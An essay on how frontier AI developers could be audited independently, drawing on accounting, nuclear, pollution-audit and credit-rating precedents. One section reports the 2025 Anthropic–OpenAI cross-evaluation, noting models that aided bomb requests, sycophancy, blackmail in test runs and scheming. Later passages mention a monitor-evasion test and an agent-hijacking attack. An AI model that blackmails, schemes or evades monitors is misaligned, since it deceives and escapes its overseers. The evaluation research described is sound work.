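A clean opinion on a firm's system does not certify every audit, so Deloitte could have been honest and still missed what went wrong at Enron. The evidence about the other big firms is more damaging. According to CFO magazine's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, exhibits to an SEC draft report on the profession's self-regulation showed that the five firms frequently found major flaws in one another's audits but gave one another high marks in public. When PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed KPMG in 1999, for example, it found many violations of auditing standards. The SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, criticised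 that review in detail in a March 2000 letter to the Public Oversight Board. If the Journal's account is right, the reviewers had enough skill and access to find the faults but would not report them in a way that hurt a fellow firm.

Nobody overseeing the firms corrected this. An SEC spokeswoman said that the draft report "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman. Pitt had worked as a lawyer for all five firms, though CNN notes there was no specific evidence that he had cancelled the report. The Public Oversight Board depended on the accounting profession for money, and in 2000 the profession refused to pay for reviews of the firms' independence that the SEC had asked the board to run. The board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself.

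Congress then created a government-backed inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that its reports were less informative than the peer reviews. They studied 483 inspection reports from a two-year period and changes in auditors' market shares, according to CFO's article on an earlier draft. Clients did not seem to treat the inspection reports as a signal of an auditor's quality, though they had learned something from peer reviews, mainly from the kind of information that the PCAOB keeps private. The PCAOB used peer review reports to identify weaker firms for its first round of inspections, according to Lennox and Pittman's own summary.

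This finding doesn't vindicate the five giants, because most of the 483 reports must have concerned small firms. Only four giants remained after Andersen's collapse. A small firm could choose its reviewer from hundreds of others and might never deal with it again, whereas the giants had only one another to choose from. There are also few frontier developers, so the giants are the better guide to how they would behave. Lennox and Pittman also measured what clients could learn from the reports, not whether inspections improve audits. In the earlier draft, they credited the PCAOB with a "remedial" role, meaning that firms fixed the faults inspectors found.

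### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators oversee INPO, yet they gave it ample authority to press any one of them to change, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. (The commission, or NRC, is the federal nuclear regulator.)

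About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are permanent INPO staff and others are operators and engineers on loan from other companies' plants. They watch crews at work, inspect equipment and interview staff, and compare what they find with INPO's criteria, which go beyond the legal minimum. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place explained that the team writes up a large enough gap as an area for improvement. Between visits, INPO collects performance data from the plants, which lets a company compare its reactors with the rest of the industry.

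INPO uses the team's work to give the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Michael Morris, then chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, said the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

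Poor grades also cost money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the NRC, notes that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The operators have another reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls these contributions retrospective premiums, and they can reach about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It could also lose far more if the public turned against nuclear power.

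*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this shared exposure. Rees judged INPO a surprising success and called it "communitarian" regulation, in which members of an industry hold one another to common values. But he also thought that INPO needed the NRC behind it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's two top executives left within months.

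Later evidence is mostly favourable, though much of it comes from the industry. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the late 2000s, Claims Journal reports. A reactor that breaks down less often is probably better run, but INPO doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules and stronger companies bought many of the weaker plants. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

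INPO's secrecy probably makes its reviews franker, since plant staff can admit mistakes without the public finding out. But the public also has to trust the industry about the grades. In 1990, two members of Congress asked for an official review of INPO's relationship with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which led to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The two bodies still work closely, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO is a good way to improve plants, but people outside the industry have to rely on the NRC to know whether a particular plant is safe.

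### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

AI companies have tried peer review at least once. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic's tests, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's tests (OpenAI, 2025) covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

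Both teams worked through the public API, the interface that software developers pay to use. Each company relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic's team could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's flagship o3-pro because Anthropic's software did not work well with that model. The tests covered the models but not either company's monitoring.

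Anthropic had one Claude model play the user in thousands of long simulated conversations and another score the results. No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", meaning seriously at odds with its developers' intentions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including requests for advice on making improvised bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after just a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Some models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. In one fictional scenario designed to tempt a model into blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

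OpenAI's team found that the Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or covertly working against instructions, on tests for it.

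Neither company seems to have used the exercise to attack the other. Bowman and colleagues rated o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI reported tests on which Claude beat OpenAI's models. Both companies also published specific failures, some with conversation excerpts, which is more than the big audit firms told the public about one another. The companies sensibly exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but outsiders cannot know whether this led either to soften its findings.

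The exercise also showed that rivals are limited as testers because they know their own models best. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the software's tools in about 6% of transcripts. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed prompts that people had devised to trick OpenAI's models, so those tests may have missed weaknesses in Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

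The 2025 exercise was also an easy case. The models had been on sale for weeks or months, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and neither company could delay the other's next release. A harsh finding about an unreleased model would harm a developer far more, and the exercise gives no evidence of how a rival would behave in that situation.

### Why it has not become routine

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). A company that tests a rival's models with the rival's permission can lose that permission for reasons unrelated to safety.

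In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed talks on a second round of cross-testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describe the talks as still under way. They report that under the proposed contract, each company would test the other's commercial models through the API and keep none of the data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays second-hand coverage that the companies had already abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither company has since announced a signed agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI chose four outside evaluators, none of them a rival developer.

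Trade secrets are one likely obstacle. Ehsan argues that a tester learns where its competitor's model fails, and could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Banning testers from keeping data would reduce the risk of distillation, but they would still remember what they had learned. Nuclear operators have less to hide from one another because they run similar reactors and mostly do not compete for customers. Frontier developers sell rival products to the same buyers, so they may offer little more than API access to released models. That would not be enough for the assessment of internal controls in the White House accord.

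Lawyers may also object. If a rival warns a developer in writing that its model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Musk said the liability would be "enormous". This written record is much of the benefit of cross-testing for the public, but Ehsan concludes that a voluntary system is unstable, because the first company to join acquires such a record while those that stay out avoid it.

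AI companies also share less of the loss from one another's failures than nuclear operators do. A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, but a smaller scandal would probably send customers to competitors. When Andersen failed, most of its clients moved to the four remaining large accounting firms, so those firms profited, including the one that had just given Andersen a passing review. If frontier developers had to help pay the damages when a competitor's model caused a disaster, as reactor owners do for one another's accidents, they would have a much stronger reason to examine each other's models closely and insist on repairs.

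Fear of retaliation is strongest when two companies review each other directly. If OpenAI's testers write a damaging report about Anthropic, Anthropic's testers can respond with one about OpenAI, so both may prefer to be gentle. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other might do little for safety. A hostile reviewer creates the opposite problem. Musk has sued OpenAI, so many people would doubt even a justified alarm from xAI about an OpenAI model. INPO reduces both dangers by mixing reviewers from several companies with permanent staff and giving the grade in its own name.

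INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant whose owner ignored its peers. The SEC oversaw the audit firms but did not make them report their findings frankly, so a regulator's formal power is not enough. Musk's plan resembles the nuclear arrangement in keeping the government as a last resort, but the United States has no AI agency that can shut down what it finds unsafe, as the NRC can.

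A developer can still help check its rivals without judging them itself. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and saw more promise in releasing test materials for others to use. Anthropic has published several of its tests, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. An outside evaluator could run such tests on every company's models, including Anthropic's, without giving any company access to a competitor's systems.

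## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

An outside evaluator that sells no AI model of its own doesn't compete with the developer, but it still needs an income. Under the White House accord, each company is to hire its own auditor, and will presumably pay the bill. Bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Few people have managed to test how this affects the auditor's conclusions, because an industry rarely uses two payment systems side by side. The best test so far comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

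### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and files a report. The plant chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this system worked in practice and what happened when the researchers changed it.

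The scheme already had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator gave the reports little attention because it did not believe them. Industry then went to court to have the scheme scrapped on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

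The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules included back-checks, in which a second party repeats part of an audit to check its accuracy.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
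| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Agreed with the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks |

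For comparison, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than a very low reading. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

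Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a survey of pollution at 408 of the plants. Excluding those getting extra government inspections in a separate experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest reports changed the plants'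 behaviour because they went to a regulator that could penalize the plants, and the accord gives no one outside the company that role.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new rules, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them together. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depended on the others. With a generous fee but no back-checks, auditors could have taken both the fee and a bribe, and back-checks would have been weak if plants still rewarded auditors for leniency. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, so the higher fee, which added only 21,000 to its income, did not cover the extra expense.

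A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about AI safeguards. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. But two competent evaluators could examine the same monitoring software and honestly disagree about whether it was good enough. That probably makes the choice of auditor matter more in AI, because a lenient evaluator can resolve each doubtful point in the client's favour without falsifying anything.

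### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who wanted accurate ones, but in the 1970s the main US agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which followed in 1974. In the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

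John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was larger or the issuer's credit was weaker. S&P could have been correcting ratings that had been too low, but that would not easily explain why only these bonds' ratings rose.

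Later work supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite research by John Griffin and Dragon Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, but the published ratings did not fully reflect the surveillance team's judgement.

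More competition among auditors can make their judgments less reliable when clients choose their auditor. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. Where Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can more easily walk away from a strict one. Similarly, adding new AI evaluators may not keep standards high if AI companies choose which ones to hire.

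Issuers also shopped around, since they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the ones whose ratings they used. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies under which they would charge issuers upfront. An AI developer could shop in a similar way by commissioning three evaluations and publishing only the most favorable. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they engage would make this harder and would cost almost nothing.

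Defenders of issuer-pays answer that reputation keeps the agencies honest. A rating is worth buying only while investors believe it, so an agency that inflated one client's rating would make its ratings less valuable to all its other clients. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, found evidence for this in 2003. They tested whether agencies held back downgrades to please issuers, and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

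The strength of this argument depends largely on how many clients the agency has. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency loses little income if one of them leaves. But before the 2008 crisis, a small number of banks brought the agencies many lucrative mortgage securities to rate, and each bank could take a great deal of business elsewhere. In a 2009 theoretical paper, Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Evaluators of frontier AI have only a handful of possible clients, so their position is closer to that of agencies rating mortgage securities than of agencies rating ordinary bonds.

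### What honesty costs

A small model makes these arguments easier to compare. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards and can either report it or write a clean report. Let V be the value of its future business with that developer, and d the fall in the chance of renewal after a bad report. Honesty then costs the evaluator dV on average. Let q be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L the evaluator's loss if that happens, in clients, reputation and damages. A false report then costs qL on average. An evaluator that cared only about money would be honest when

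qL ≥ dV.

If an auditor's future business with a company is worth $10 million and an unfavorable report cuts the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the auditor $5 million on average. If being caught hiding problems would cost the auditor $20 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is above 25%.

| Illustrative case | V | d | L | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
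|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10m | 0.5 | $20m | 25% |
| The evaluator also sells the developer other services | $30m | 0.5 | $20m | 75% |
| A new evaluator with little reputation to lose | $10m | 0.5 | $5m | 100% |
| A third party assigns evaluators at random | $10m | 0.05 | $20m | 2.5% |

In Gujarat, random assignment brought d close to zero and back-checks raised q. Even with a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor that cheated repeatedly was likely to have a false reading checked. If it falsified one reading at each of ten plants, the chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of those readings was about 89%.

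In these terms, defenders of issuer-pays claim that L is large and q is high enough. This claim is more plausible for bonds than for AI. Bonds default publicly and in large numbers, so over a decade anyone can see which agencies' ratings were too generous. A model with poor safeguards may do no visible harm for years, and the developer keeps the records that would show a bad evaluation. When harm does occur, the evaluator can often say that nobody could have foreseen it.

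In the model, the evaluator calculates whether leniency is in its interest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an evaluator would not notice its own leniency, so the threat of exposure might have little effect. But in Gujarat, the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported differently at the two kinds of plant, so incentives clearly made a difference there, whether or not any leniency was conscious.

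V can be something other than money. For an AI evaluator, the most valuable thing a developer can offer may be early access to its next model.

### How AI evaluators get their money

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that assesses how capable and dangerous AI agents are, has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. In 2026 OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR did not accept payment for the work, according to CNBC (2026). It relies on contributions instead, and in August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

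An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, but takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A donor could pay for the computing power but could not buy access to unreleased models.

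Charitable funding doesn't make an evaluator strong either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. An evaluator with its own funding can refuse bad terms, which is a considerable advantage, but the developer can then turn to a more accommodating evaluator.

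Donors have interests too. Many AI safety donors give because they think advanced AI may be catastrophic. An evaluator that kept finding models safe might worry about its next grant, in which case d and V would work in the opposite direction and favor alarming findings. Other donors have invested in the industry. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the best-known funders of AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic, which gives them a financial reason to want it to do well, whatever their reasons for giving.

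A donor's influence is easier to limit than a client's, because a donor normally has no say over which models the evaluator sees. An evaluator can publish its donors' names and their stakes in AI companies, cap the share of its budget that comes from any one donor, and insist on grants that run for several years whatever it reports. Fast growth makes these protections harder to keep. The $71 million committed to METR is about five times the contributions it received in 2024, and if it hires staff to match, it will have to raise similar sums again.

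In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its first group of embedded assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and provides devices and workspace. These benefits are a weak reward because they are mostly useless outside the project. The prospect of further work is probably a stronger one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still refuse the fuller assessment that Transluce wants.

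Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an earlier project in which the two organisations tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo also builds monitors that watch coding agents for failures such as leaking secrets or exceeding their instructions, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Developers of coding agents are natural customers for these monitors, or natural partners in distributing them. An evaluator that wants developers to adopt its product has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if it isn't paid for the evaluation.

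Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, is the hardest of the four to describe as an auditor. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal.

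If that report is right, Goodfire showed independence of mind, but the case also shows how large V can become. Suppose a company's owners could one day sell it to a developer for $5 billion, and a harsh report would lower the chance of a sale by one percentage point. Honesty would then cost them $50 million on average, more than the whole of L in the starting case. A contract could deal with this by barring a developer from buying its assessor for some years after the assessment.

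In September Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. CNBC reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but says long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to try out parts of the same approach with their own money.

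Accenture is so large that losing the evaluation contract would do it little harm. But it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. NPR notes that neither company addressed this potential conflict in its press release. The relevant V is everything Accenture hopes to earn from its connection with Anthropic, just as Arthur Andersen's V included the millions in consulting fees it earned from Enron while auditing it. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that its own arrangement should be temporary, though it has not said when it will end.

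Investors are also putting money into evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Such funding frees a young company for a while from depending on any one client, but the investors will want a return. An evaluator could earn that return by selling to the banks, hospitals and law firms that buy AI models. These customers want accurate results about what they are buying, much as investors once did when they paid for bond ratings. But AI customers have less reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

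### A pool, a levy or a lottery

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay assessors, so that developers would not do so themselves. The leading AI companies would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. At the spending levels the paper cites, that comes to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

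The sums look adequate, because a single contribution of $50 million would be nearly four times what METR received in 2024. But capital spending is a poor base for the charge, because a developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider may have little capital spending. A charge based on revenue or on the amount spent training models would be harder to avoid.

The larger weakness is that companies could stop contributing. No evaluator would depend on a single developer, but the fund would depend on all of them, and its managers would know which evaluators had annoyed the contributors. The conflict of interest would remain, though it would be weaker than before because a company would have to leave the fund altogether to punish one harsh report. The fund would also become the profession's main customer, so an evaluator that its managers disliked might find no other work. Fixed terms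 for the managers, published reasons for each choice of evaluator and some money from outside donors would all help.

A levy is a fund that companies must pay into by law, so no developer can shrink it by leaving. FINRA's compulsory fees work this way, and American drug companies pay user fees to the regulator that reviews their products but don't choose the reviewer. A levy based on revenue could also answer part of the complaint that audits burden small companies too heavily. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million and one with $50 million would pay $50,000. But Congress would have to pass the levy, and somebody would still have to decide who gets the money. If developers could still choose their evaluators and send the bill to the fund, the evaluators would have almost as much reason to please them as they do now.

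That is why the Gujarat researchers changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid. Assigning evaluators at random would do most to reduce d, but it works best where many auditors can do the same job. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing plants, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers had work for. Very few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. A group that tests models' knowledge of pathogens cannot easily take over assessing whether a model deceives its developers. If three groups are qualified for a task and one has a conflict of interest, the lottery can only choose between the other two, and a developer could cultivate both.

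Developers would also want to keep some people out of their offices. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who work there, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but under random assignment, a developer with an unrestricted veto could reject every strict evaluator until it was assigned a lenient one. The developer should have to state its objection, and someone else should decide whether it is sound.

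Insurers would have a different incentive when choosing evaluators, because they pay when things go wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, a safety inspection system that now covers cars and medical devices. An insurer that accepted flattering inspections would have to pay when unsafe boilers burst. In AI, insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that passed a strict evaluation, which would give careful developers a financial reason to hire a demanding evaluator.

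Boilers burst often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked, and each explosion did limited damage. Insurers have much less experience with AI companies to learn from, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer also cares only about harm its client would be liable for. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are harder to insure because they may be global, and argue that strong liability laws would have to come first. Until then, an insurer might focus on leaks of customers' data and give very little attention to a catastrophe that would bankrupt both it and its client.

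Public funding does the most to remove an auditor's financial dependence on developers. CAISI, the US government's testing body, and Britain's AI Security Institute do not rely on developers' fees, and they have found faults in developers' products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

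But governments have their own interests. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones may not welcome a damning report about them, and it may also be one of their large customers. A legislature can cut the budget of an institute whose findings it dislikes. Public salaries also make it hard to keep staff whom developers want to hire. A long-term budget and a legal duty to publish would protect the testers from some of this pressure. They would still need the developers' cooperation, because both institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and a developer can limit what evaluators see even when it isn't paying them.

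## What keeps an auditor independent, and who checks the auditor?

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still own shares in it, hope for a job there or have designed the controls being tested. American law limits each of these ties for financial auditors, largely because of Enron's collapse, and requires inspections of their work.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to how Enron accounted for certain deals, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

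In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, discussed whether to drop Enron because its accounting was so aggressive. They kept it as a client, and one of them wrote afterwards that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron went bankrupt that December, and a jury later convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its clients and staff.

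Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars an auditor from selling its audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial software, running internal audit and doing management's job. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave that client's audit after five years, and SEC rules bar them from returning for another five. Under the Act's cooling-off rule, a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year.

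The SEC has four principles for judging ties between auditor and client that no specific rule covers. Three closely match threats in the accountants' ethics code: self-interest, self-review and advocacy. The fourth bars an auditor from acting as the client's manager or employee.

Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting did. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to manipulate their earnings. The same year Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no sign that non-audit fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Even if DeFond and his colleagues are right, the ban is a reasonable way to protect the appearance of independence, because no outsider could have known whether the $27 million affected Andersen's judgement.

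### Should auditors have to rotate?

A new audit partner has no earlier opinion to defend. In a 2014 study, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang examined compulsory partner rotation in China, using records of how often auditors made clients correct their draft accounts. Auditors required more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably took more care because a successor was about to read the files.

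The European Union goes further and requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, usually after ten years. The evidence for this rule is weaker. In a 2004 study of American companies, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. Troubled companies change auditors more often, which could explain part of that result. But Mara Cameran and colleagues found lower audit quality in the first three years in Italy too, where the law required the change. Large American audit firms told congressional investigators in 2003 that rotation would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%, although they had an interest in keeping their clients.

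A new AI evaluator would probably need longer to learn a developer's systems than a new accountant would need to learn a client's books, because each developer builds its own monitoring systems and there are no common rules like those in accounting. There are also so few evaluators that a developer forced to change might not find a suitable replacement. Rotating the person who leads the work, rather than the firm, would keep most of the benefit with fewer of these problems. Rotation is not enough by itself, since Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a plant and still got false reports.

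### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, which Congress created in the same Act to inspect audit firms, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. Audit firms therefore cannot cut off its funding, as the profession could with the Public Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget and rules.

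PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. They choose most audits by risk and a few at random, according to Thomson Reuters, and examine parts of each one. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it. The most serious faults go into Part I.A of the public report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

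In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A fault.

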